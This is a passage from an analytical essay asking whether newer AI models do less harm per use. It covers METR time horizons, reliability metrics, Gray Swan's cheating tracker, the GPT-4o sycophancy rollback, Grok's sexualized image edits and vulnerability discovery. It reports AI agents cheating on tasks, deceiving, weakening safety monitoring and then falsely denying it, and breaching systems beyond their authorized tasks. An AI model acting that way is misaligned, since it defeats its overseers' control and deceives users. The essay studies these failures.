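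A staged release might not have caught the school bus fault either. Cars in Austin passed school buses about 1.5 times a week, so a trial on 1% of the cars would have taken more than a year, on average, to produce one case. Floods are a different problem, because an operator can avoid dangerous conditions only if it recognizes them in time, and in Atlanta the flooding began before the warning was issued.

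Better preparation could prevent some failures that a small trial would miss. Koopman argues that companies should be ready for foreseeable situations before they expand, and notes that a safety standard for autonomous vehicles has mentioned wildfires since 2020. Road construction is at least as easy to foresee. Koopman also complains that outsiders usually have only a company's word that it has fixed a problem. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study of Waymo's crashes, said in Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* that the present system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

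Hospitals can start more safely by running a model silently on their own patients, comparing its predictions with what happens, and showing doctors nothing until it performs well. A robotaxi company can do something similar by keeping a trained driver in the car. These trials can show how a system handles local patients or streets before anyone depends on it. But a silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the alerts, so the hospital has to keep checking after it turns them on.

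## Do more capable models do less harm per use?

Waymo has spent years improving a system with one job, while developers of chatbots and AI agents replace their main models every few months, and customers give each new model harder work. For these products, the first-day claim mostly means that each new model should do less harm per use than the one before. Nobody publishes harm per use for successive models, so the evidence comes from tests of how often models fail or misbehave, and from accounts of incidents and bad updates.

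### Time horizons

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon, now the most widely quoted measure of progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The best public model at the time had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. These hours are how long the tasks take people, and the models usually finish much sooner.

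We can turn a horizon into a failure rate if we suppose that a model is equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work. With a constant rate h, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−ht). At the horizon T that chance is one half, so

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{T}$$

A model with a one-hour horizon fails 0.69 times per hour of work, and a model with a 27-hour horizon fails 0.026 times. Someone who kept assigning one-hour tasks would have seen the share that failed drop from 50% to 2.5%.

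Someone who always assigned tasks as long as the horizon would have seen half of them fail each year. In the later year, that user would have done far more between failures, but if each failure wasted all the work on that task, half the work would still have been wasted. The mix of tasks has changed here too, by length rather than type.

The change of task set makes the comparison less exact. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because the best models were passing nearly all of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 0.01 to 0.13 failures per hour. The trend is more certain than any single estimate. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at about 196 days. ErnestScribbler (2026), in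 *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

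### Is the failure rate constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), after noticing that success rates in METR's early results fell with task length in a pattern like radioactive decay. A long task might consist of many steps, where failing any one step fails the whole task. Doubling the length would then square the chance of success, and the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

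Ord gave up the idea in February 2026. A reanalysis of METR's data had allowed the failure rate to change during a task, using the formula

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/T)^k}$$

where k = 1 is the constant rate and a smaller k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, put the typical value at about 0.6, with little change as models improved, and the human value at about 0.37. Newer models failed less at every point in a task, but the shape of the curve stayed much the same.

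For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the two assumptions give these failure rates:

| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 1 hour | 2.5% | 9% |
| 8 hours | 19% | 28% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 54 hours | 75% | 65% |

The constant and falling rates differ most on short tasks, where the falling rate implies about 20 times as many failures. Under the falling rate, one-hour tasks became about five times safer between March 2025 and November 2026, rather than 20 times. The longest task that the model completes 99% of the time (its 99% horizon) is 23 minutes under the constant rate and less than a minute and a half under the falling one. The data aren't enough to determine which is right. METR's own curve, which has a third shape, fits slightly better than the falling rate, and Ord notes that it makes the 99% horizon 20 times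 longer. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain", which is a problem because a user who worries about harm cares much more about the last 1% of failures than the first 50%.

A rate may fall because the bad cases drop out first, as in a batch of electronic parts, rather than because models improve with use. A model tends to fail early on the tasks that are hardest for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some support for this explanation. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a user learned to avoid the tasks that always fail, and the model succeeded half the time on those with mixed results, the failure rate would drop from 50% to 25% with no change to the model.

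Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By that measure the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones, but a tenfold longer horizon can't be treated as a fixed amount of added safety.

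### From test failures to real work

A failure on METR's tasks harms nobody, because the model works in a closed environment. The score is also the same whether an agent stops and admits it can't finish or makes a mistake that would have done damage in a real office.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR says that models do worse on messy tasks and much worse when a person judges the whole result. The November update added work that calls for judgment, in which models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

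Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style figures from a general index of ability and some of the tasks that staff hand over may be impossible for anyone, but only a large error would eliminate the gap.

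OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If agents are equally likely to fail at any point in a task, failures per hour of work nearly halved in those seven months. On METR's trend, they would have halved twice in about the same time. The failure rate on real work therefore seems to be falling too, but from a much higher level and perhaps half as fast.

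People fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* objects that METR holds models to a fixed success rate instead of comparing them with the people it timed. In METR's early data, people succeeded at 90-minute tasks about half the time. A model can therefore fail often and still match people, although it may fail in ways that managers are less used to catching.

### Reliability compared with accuracy

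*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton, tries to measure how agents fail as well as how often. The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, renamed and reordered the data, and made the agent's tools fail 20% of the time.

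Their twelve metrics fall under four headings. Consistency is whether repeated runs give the same result by similar steps and at similar cost. Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools break or the wording changes. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the breaches are.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, but agents did not get much better at telling their own successes from their failures, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at it. Most models handled broken tools well but could still do worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were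 often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

It would be easy to conclude that harm per use has barely fallen, but the overall score can't support this. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so that a model does not look reliable merely because it fails less. Take their measure of whether an agent gets the same outcome each time. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the score for that task is

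$$(2p - 1)^2$$

An agent that always fails scores 1 for consistency, and so does an agent that always succeeds. One that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it 80% of the time therefore becomes much less consistent by this measure, even though most of its users would welcome the change.

The group left safety out of the overall score, because averaging could hide a rare disaster. They calculate it separately as

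$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

The part after the minus sign is very nearly the harm rate per task times average severity. Recent models did best on this part. They broke far fewer rules in τ-bench than older models, and each company's most capable models had the best compliance. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common. So the measure closest to harm per use clearly improved, while the headline score hardly changed.

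I would not lean on it too heavily; there are only 26 customer service tasks behind it, and another AI model judged the violations.

The severity scale also covers a much narrower range than real losses do. It counts a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1, so the worst possible breach weighs only four times as much as a trivial one.

The Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper* that they might be wrong, because unpredictable failures may be too few to matter if accuracy gets high enough. But they think an agent working alone on serious matters needs to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that current methods will get there. They also point out that a straight line through their data reaches perfect reliability within three years. They don't expect that trend to hold, because they think going from 99% to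 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, much as it was for Duane's machinery.

### Single tries and repeated tries

A model that answers 97% of questions correctly will get 20 in a row right only 54% of the time, if its errors are independent. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test published in November 2026, tests for this kind of weakness with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

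In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a question family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The worst of the 18 scored 18.6%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

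These error rates come from a test that is harder than ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models, all available by mid-2026, had gotten it wrong in four tries. Because those models' mistakes helped choose the questions, the test also puts them at a disadvantage against newer models, and part of any improvement since then could come from the selection. Still, the test shows that a user can't infer from one correct answer that the next will be correct, even on a simple question.

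### Misbehavior from one version to the next

Failing at a task is different from lying about it or cheating. Developers report tests for lying and cheating in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Sometimes they run the same test on an old model and its successor.

OpenAI has reported both worse and better results for newer models. According to its system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025), o3 made false claims on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly (59%, compared with 47%), and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that deceptive responses, such as claiming to have done work that the model had not done, fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5 in conversations typical of ChatGPT's real traffic. When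 OpenAI removed the pictures from questions about pictures, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) that its two new models took shortcuts 65% less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tasks where models are prone to take them. A typical shortcut is to write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

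Each developer chooses which tests to publish, and may drop one when it becomes too easy or embarrassing. An outside tester who runs the same test on everyone's models avoids this. The security company Gray Swan began to publish such results in December 2026, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives agents tasks in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
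|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are also the two most capable models on Epoch AI's index, so ability and good behavior are correlated in this small sample. But Fable cheats five times as often as Astra, a difference that ability does not obviously explain. The two Google models' rates differ almost eightfold, though that isn't a clean comparison of generations either, because Flash is Google's smaller and cheaper line. The tracker is also too new to show a trend. If Gray Swan keeps the same scenarios for several years, the tracker will become one of the better records of misbehavior by version, at least until developers start training on similar cases.

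Released models are also a selected group. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A comparison of released models alone would miss the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra. It is good for the public that testing kept a worse model out of use, but less reassuring that development produced a newer and presumably more capable model that behaved worse. Shelving a model also does not prevent all harm, since OpenAI's agents have broken into other organizations' systems during evaluations.

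By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had also publicly described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune (October 2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.

Most of the 19 cases date from early summer, but this doesn't show that the agents have since improved, because incidents take time to come to light. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. A similar delay would keep many of the autumn's incidents off a list that ends in mid-October. We also don't know how many tasks the agents ran each month, so we can't turn the count into a rate.

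### Updates that made a product worse

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. On April 27, OpenAI gave the model new instructions to curb the flattery. It began restoring the old version on April 28 and finished about a day later.

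OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened another signal that had been limiting the model's flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

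The repair took four days, which is quick compared with aviation, where the 737 MAX was out of service for 20 months. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so a large share of them could have used the faulty version before it was fixed. A staged release did not help, because people in the trial liked being flattered. Restoring the old version only undid the regression, so GPT-4o kept any sycophancy it had before the update.

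The problem with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, took longer to address. On December 29, 2025, X began to let users edit any posted picture with one click, and many of them asked Grok to undress the people in it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over the next 11 days and estimated that about 3 million of the total were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying customers on January 9 and added technical restrictions on January 14, after 16 days. Later that month, Reuters reporters found that Grok still often sexualized pictures of people even when told that those people had not consented.

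This is one of the few cases where we can quantify both the harm and the exposure. About 65% of the images were sexualized, and about one in 200 appeared to sexualize a child. By January, X had given Grok a new ability, made it easy to reach, and done too little to stop deliberate misuse, but the model was no less capable than it had been in November. A system's harm per use can therefore rise suddenly without any loss of accuracy, and accuracy tests would not detect the change.

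### Which measures have an exposure figure

The measures sort themselves fairly well by how they have moved and what we can divide them by:

| Measure | Movement across versions | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hour of work on METR's tasks | Steady fall | Known, for test tasks |
| Failures on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks | Fall from March to October 2026 | Known, for tasks that staff assigned |
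| Rule violations on τ-bench | Clear fall in recent models | Known, for test tasks |
| Consistency of outcomes | Little change, some reversals | Known, for test tasks |
| False claims and deception in OpenAI's tests | Both directions | Known, for test questions and sampled conversations |
| Cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios | No trend yet | Known, for test runs |
| Sycophancy after the GPT-4o update | Rise, then return to the earlier level | Users known roughly, harm never counted |
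| OpenAI's published agent incidents | Unclear | Unknown |

The measures that improve steadily mostly track whether a model can do a task, and they come from tests, where researchers can easily count attempts. Records of actual harm usually don't include how much the models were used. Pan and colleagues propose using such incident reports only to sort failures by cause. They also propose that public incident registries record how many systems are in use and how many hours or tool calls those systems have run. Until someone collects this data, the claim that newer models do less harm per use depends on how well behavior in tests predicts behavior elsewhere.

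### Does alignment training carry over?

When a test reveals that a model lies or cheats, its developers usually respond with more training. If the training changes the model's behavior in general, the rate of lying or cheating falls in use as well as on the test. If it only teaches the model to handle situations like those in the test, the rate on the test can fall much more than the rate in use. Suppose a model is equally prone to deception in 100 equally common kinds of situation, and the developers test for one of them. Training that fixes only that kind would lower the rate on the test to zero and the rate in use by 1%.

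Anthropic has evidence of both outcomes. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models, using a test of fictional dilemmas in which a model can misbehave. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but it did no better on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its own misbehavior on the test to about zero even though giving advice is a rather different activity. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

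Bad behavior can spread from narrow training as well. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The resulting model gave alarming answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave people. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from the reasons the examples implied for writing it. This fits the Anthropic result, in which training about reasons and principles carried over but training on the right answers did not.

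Neither experiment shows how widely the better methods generalize. Seven months after the first results, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has good reason to want its training to work, so this admission deserves some weight. It is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that one kind of training carried over to one test and another kind did not.

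A repair to a model's conduct may fix only part of a fault. The reliability growth models of Jelinski and Moranda and of Bishop and Bloomfield cannot represent such a repair, because they treat a fault as either present or gone. A developer could find out how much of the fault remains by keeping some audits entirely out of training and running them on every version, including those it decides not to release.

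## Do attackers adapt faster than defences improve?

Reliability growth models assume that failures occur at random, which is not true when an attacker studies a system and changes methods to make it fail or to misuse it. If a repair removes only part of a fault, ordinary users may never run into the rest, but an attacker will look for it. Unlike ordinary users, an attacker may also respond to a repair by looking for a different fault, as a burglar who finds a new lock on the door may try the window.

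The security researcher Ross Anderson used reliability models to argue that a large number of rare flaws favours attackers, because they need to find only one while defenders need to find them all. Suppose a program has 1,000 security flaws, each of which would take one person an average of 1,000 years to find. An attacker working alone finds one in about a year. A team of 100 defenders finds about 95 in the same year, but the attacker's flaw is probably one of the other 905. The defenders would need 23 years to find 90% of the flaws.

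Outnumbering the attacker still helps the defenders. Over the long run, the share of flaws the attacker finds first equals the attacker's share of all the searching. Here that share is 1 in 101, so the attacker finds about 10 of the 1,000 flaws first.

### The quiet period after release

Ordinary bugs are usually found fastest right after a program's release. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the same is true of vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The study covered 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. For each release, it compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second.

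In 62% of releases, the wait from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second. That share would be about half if people found vulnerabilities at a constant rate, and less than half if repairs were using up the easy flaws. By this measure, people did not find vulnerabilities fastest right after release. The median first wait was 110 days, and the first wait was typically about one and a half times as long as the second.

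Clark and colleagues call the quiet period a honeymoon and attribute it to attackers' unfamiliarity with a new release. As evidence, they found that 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions, so these flaws were not obvious. The honeymoon was also relatively longer when the first vulnerability was in new code, which attackers had not had time to study.

Unfamiliarity may be only part of the explanation, because a new release also has few users at first, which gives people less reason to attack it. The data use the dates of public reports, so they would not show that an attacker had found a flaw in the first week and kept it secret. The 700 releases are also not independent, because versions of the same program share code and flaws.

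### Does the search use up the flaws?

The rate of vulnerability discovery can still decline after a slow start. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for such a decline in four operating systems, each with 39 to 111 known vulnerabilities. He found no reliable decline in any of them and could not rule out a constant rate. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in a program, only one of the four years he examined, 1999, showed a clear decline.

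If flaws are that plentiful, announcing one may do more harm than good. Let C_pub be the damage that attackers do after an announcement, while many users have yet to install the fix. Let C_priv be the damage that a few attackers would do by exploiting the flaw in secret first, and p the chance that an attacker would have found it independently. In Rescorla's model, announcing the flaw reduces expected damage only if

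$$p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p, the chance that an attacker finds the same flaw, has to exceed 80%. With thousands of flaws left to find, it is much lower. The argument is much weaker if the company can install the fix on every machine before announcing the flaw, because C_pub is then close to zero.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter thought that weaknesses in Rescorla's data might have hidden a decline. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasize security, and traced 140 vulnerabilities to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already present when the study began in May 1998. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study's seven and a half years to 28 in the second, a decline too large to explain by chance. In Crow's power law, with calendar time in place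 of exposure, this gives a growth exponent β of about 0.57.

New code offset much of the improvement. The study's counts for each version give these yearly averages:

| Vulnerabilities reported per year | First 3.5 years | Last 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Already present in May 1998 | 16 | 8 |
| Introduced later | 5 | 9 |
| All | 21 | 17 |

Reports of old flaws halved, but the total fell by only about a fifth.

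Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. They found that vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell in both programs, but that newly written code did not become reliably safer. Part of the apparent improvement may be temporary, because researchers have had less time to find flaws in recent versions. Half of the Firefox vulnerabilities were more than 308 days old when Mozilla fixed them.

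### Reconciling the studies

These findings are compatible if the number of reports depends on how hard people search as well as on how many flaws are left. Roughly,

$$\text{reports per month} = E \times k \times F$$

where E is the hours that people spend searching, k is the chance that an hour's search finds a given flaw, and F is the number of flaws left. Just after a release, E and k rise as people take up the program and learn how it works, which produces a honeymoon. Over the following years, repairs reduce F, as they did in OpenBSD. If E doubles while F halves, reports stay level, and the record looks like the ones Rescorla studied.

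None of these studies measured how much effort went into searching. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software changed in proportion to the number of fixes. A fall in fixes could therefore reflect fewer people working on them rather than fewer remaining flaws.

Rescorla's records for two of his four systems were also too short to show a slow decline. They covered about three years, whereas the decline in OpenBSD took about six years to become statistically significant. His fitted trends sloped downward for three of the four systems, although none of the slopes was significant. But he had almost seven years of data for the other two systems, Windows NT and Solaris, so a short record can't explain why they showed no significant decline. The best reading is that finding vulnerabilities slowly uses them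 up, and that new code or a more intensive search can hide the decline.

### AI joins the search

In 2026, AI made the search for vulnerabilities much faster. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's account of two rounds of testing with Anthropic's models. Testing with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. The record compiled by Shi and colleagues averages about 180 a year, so a single evaluation found about 18 months' worth.

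Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Many were 10 or 20 years old, and the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. That flaw dates from about 1999, so it survived almost the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied and another two decades of expert scrutiny. A falling rate of discovery had shown that people were running out of flaws they could find with existing methods.

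Suppose AI makes everyone in the earlier example search 100 times as fast. The lone attacker now finds a flaw every few days, and the defenders find 90% of the flaws in 12 weeks instead of 23 years. The attacker still finds about 10 flaws first, because the attacker's share of the searching has not changed. But the defenders now find each of those flaws, on average, about five weeks after the attacker does instead of 10 years after, so the attacker has much less time to exploit it.

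Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is optimistic for similar reasons. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Holley calls the defects "finite" and says defenders can "finally find them all". In a post quoted by the blogger Nick R.J., Holley adds that an attacker could always spend months of human effort on a single bug, and that cheap discovery erodes this advantage.

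The example assumes that defenders repair every flaw as soon as they find it, but repair is often the slow step. When it announced the model, Anthropic could publicly discuss only about 1% of the bugs, presumably because developers had not yet fixed the rest. Rescorla noted that many machines stay vulnerable for months after a fix is available. If users take three months to install a fix, an attacker who learns of the flaw from the fix's announcement has three months to use it, however quickly defenders found it. Developers also keep adding new code, which can introduce new flaws.

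AI may not help both sides equally, either. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but its practical gain in finding them was unclear. That combination would favor attackers, because defenders benefit mainly from finding flaws, while attackers also have to exploit them. According to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos can carry out multi-stage network attacks on its own. Anthropic initially restricted the model to selected organizations, which gave some defenders a head start.

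### Deepfakes and intentional misuse

Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people, do harm when the software works as intended. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* covers 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, drawn from a public database of news reports. Because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, the researchers estimated exposure from the stars, a kind of bookmark, that GitHub users had given to eight deepfake programs, and gave older stars less weight.

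They then fitted a curve to the monthly incidents, allowing for this exposure, Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time, and looked for lasting changes in the gap between the actual numbers and the curve. The main analysis found an upward step in March 2022 and no recovery in the 43 months from then to the end of the data. There were 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before the step and 6.5 a month afterward.

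Reported incidents clearly rose, but it is unclear whether they rose relative to use. Stars measure interest in a program, and one person with a copy can make thousands of deepfakes. All eight programs are open source, so the estimate leaves out commercial services. The cause of the step is also uncertain. The researchers link it to the release of programs such as Roop, but Roop's GitHub page dates from May 2023, more than a year after the step, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

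When the researchers split the record into shorter periods, the adjusted figure for February to September 2025 was close to its long-run average, even though incidents had reached 13.2 a month. They suggest that incidents per available tool may have returned to their earlier level, or that the stars grew faster than the incidents. But their curve bends upward, so a figure near the average could also mean that incidents were rising about as fast as the curve.

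The study also examined 22 laws and policies. The clearest improvement followed a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020, but incidents were so rare then that the three months before the change and the three months after would each typically contain only about one, far too few to show that the policy worked.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers news reports of AI incidents in general, finds that the share of incidents caused intentionally has risen every year since 2021, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year. We would expect this if developers were fixing malfunctions while better tools attracted more misuse.

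Falling shares don't prove that malfunctions became rarer, though. If the news covers 60 malfunctions among 100 incidents in one year and 60 among 200 in a later year, their share halves while their number stays the same. Booth (2026) writes in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, partly because journalists pay more attention to AI. The tracker uses an AI model to classify incidents, and nobody has fully validated the results. The tracker also doesn't measure how much people use AI, so it can't show whether the average use became more dangerous.

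### Fraud after chip cards

Harm can fall even when attackers adapt. Thieves could easily copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card, so British banks introduced cards with chips and, from February 2006, generally required customers to enter a PIN in shops. The British card industry's figures for losses on UK cards show what happened next:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
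| Copied cards | £130 million | £170 million | £48 million |
| Online, phone and mail purchases | £151 million | £328 million | £227 million |
| All card fraud | £505 million | £610 million | £365 million |

Thieves kept copying cards' magnetic stripes, but used the copies in countries where shops did not yet check the chip. Others moved to online and phone purchases, where a chip gave no protection. Total losses from card fraud were a fifth higher in 2008 than in 2004. They then fell by 40% in two years, as more countries adopted chips and banks improved their checks on online purchases.

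Chip cards looked like a failure after their first two years, and in 2010 they looked more effective than they later proved to be. By 2016 losses were back up to £618 million, about 70% of it from online, phone and mail purchases. But people were also spending much more by card, and fraud losses were 8.3 pence per £100 spent, compared with 12.4 pence in 2008. The harm rate had therefore fallen by a third, while total harm was about the same.

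AI developers have made some progress in making safeguards harder to defeat. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that defeating one type of safeguard took its experts about 40 times as much effort on one model as on another released six months earlier, although they could still defeat the safeguards of every system they had tested.

### When defenders have the advantage

Making attacks more expensive can stop them even if some would still succeed. For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making only if

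$$p \times G > c$$

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. If a scam brings in $500 once in 1,000 attempts, the average attempt earns 50 cents. A swindler who has to spend a dollar's worth of time on each attempt will lose money. If AI cuts the cost to 5 cents, the same scam becomes profitable even though people are no easier to fool. To make it unprofitable again, defenders would have to lower the success rate below 1 in 10,000 or make each attempt more expensive. This works less well against people who attack for political or personal reasons.

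Defenders also need to repair systems faster than attackers find new methods. Suppose attackers find a new way into a system every 10 weeks on average. If each repair takes a week, the system has a known opening about 10% of the time. If each repair takes 10 weeks, it has one about 63% of the time. The harm rate in this example levels off instead of falling toward zero. If attackers and defenders both become twice as fast, it levels off at the same rate.

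A system is easiest to repair quickly when one organization controls every copy. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, suspend accounts and change the safeguards for all users at once. When people used Grok to sexualize pictures of others, xAI, which developed and ran the model, could restrict the feature for everyone, much as Uber could halt its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018. But control doesn't guarantee a quick or effective repair. The restrictions on Grok took about two weeks and did not fully work.

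Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it independently. The developer can't monitor or recall those copies, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. The developer can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model can keep the old one. Deepfake programs such as Roop have the same problem. Ecosyste.ms lists more than 6,700 forks of Roop, which are copies that other GitHub users can change. The first-day claim is therefore weakest for deliberate misuse of open models, because each copy keeps its faults while the people misusing it learn from one another.

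Open models also help defenders. A hospital can use one to look for flaws in its software without sending the code to another company, and independent researchers can study the model in detail. Defenders can also reduce harm without controlling the attackers' tools. British banks could replace cards and refuse suspicious payments even though they could not confiscate every card-copying device. A bank can protect customers from a cloned voice by calling them back on a known number before making a large transfer, whichever model produced the voice.

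Such measures take time to put in place, and safeguards on hosted models can give defenders some of that time. If an open model can break into hospital computers a year after a hosted model can, hospitals have at most a year to fix their software before attackers can use that ability without any safeguards.

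## Can the available records show a trend in rare, severe harms?

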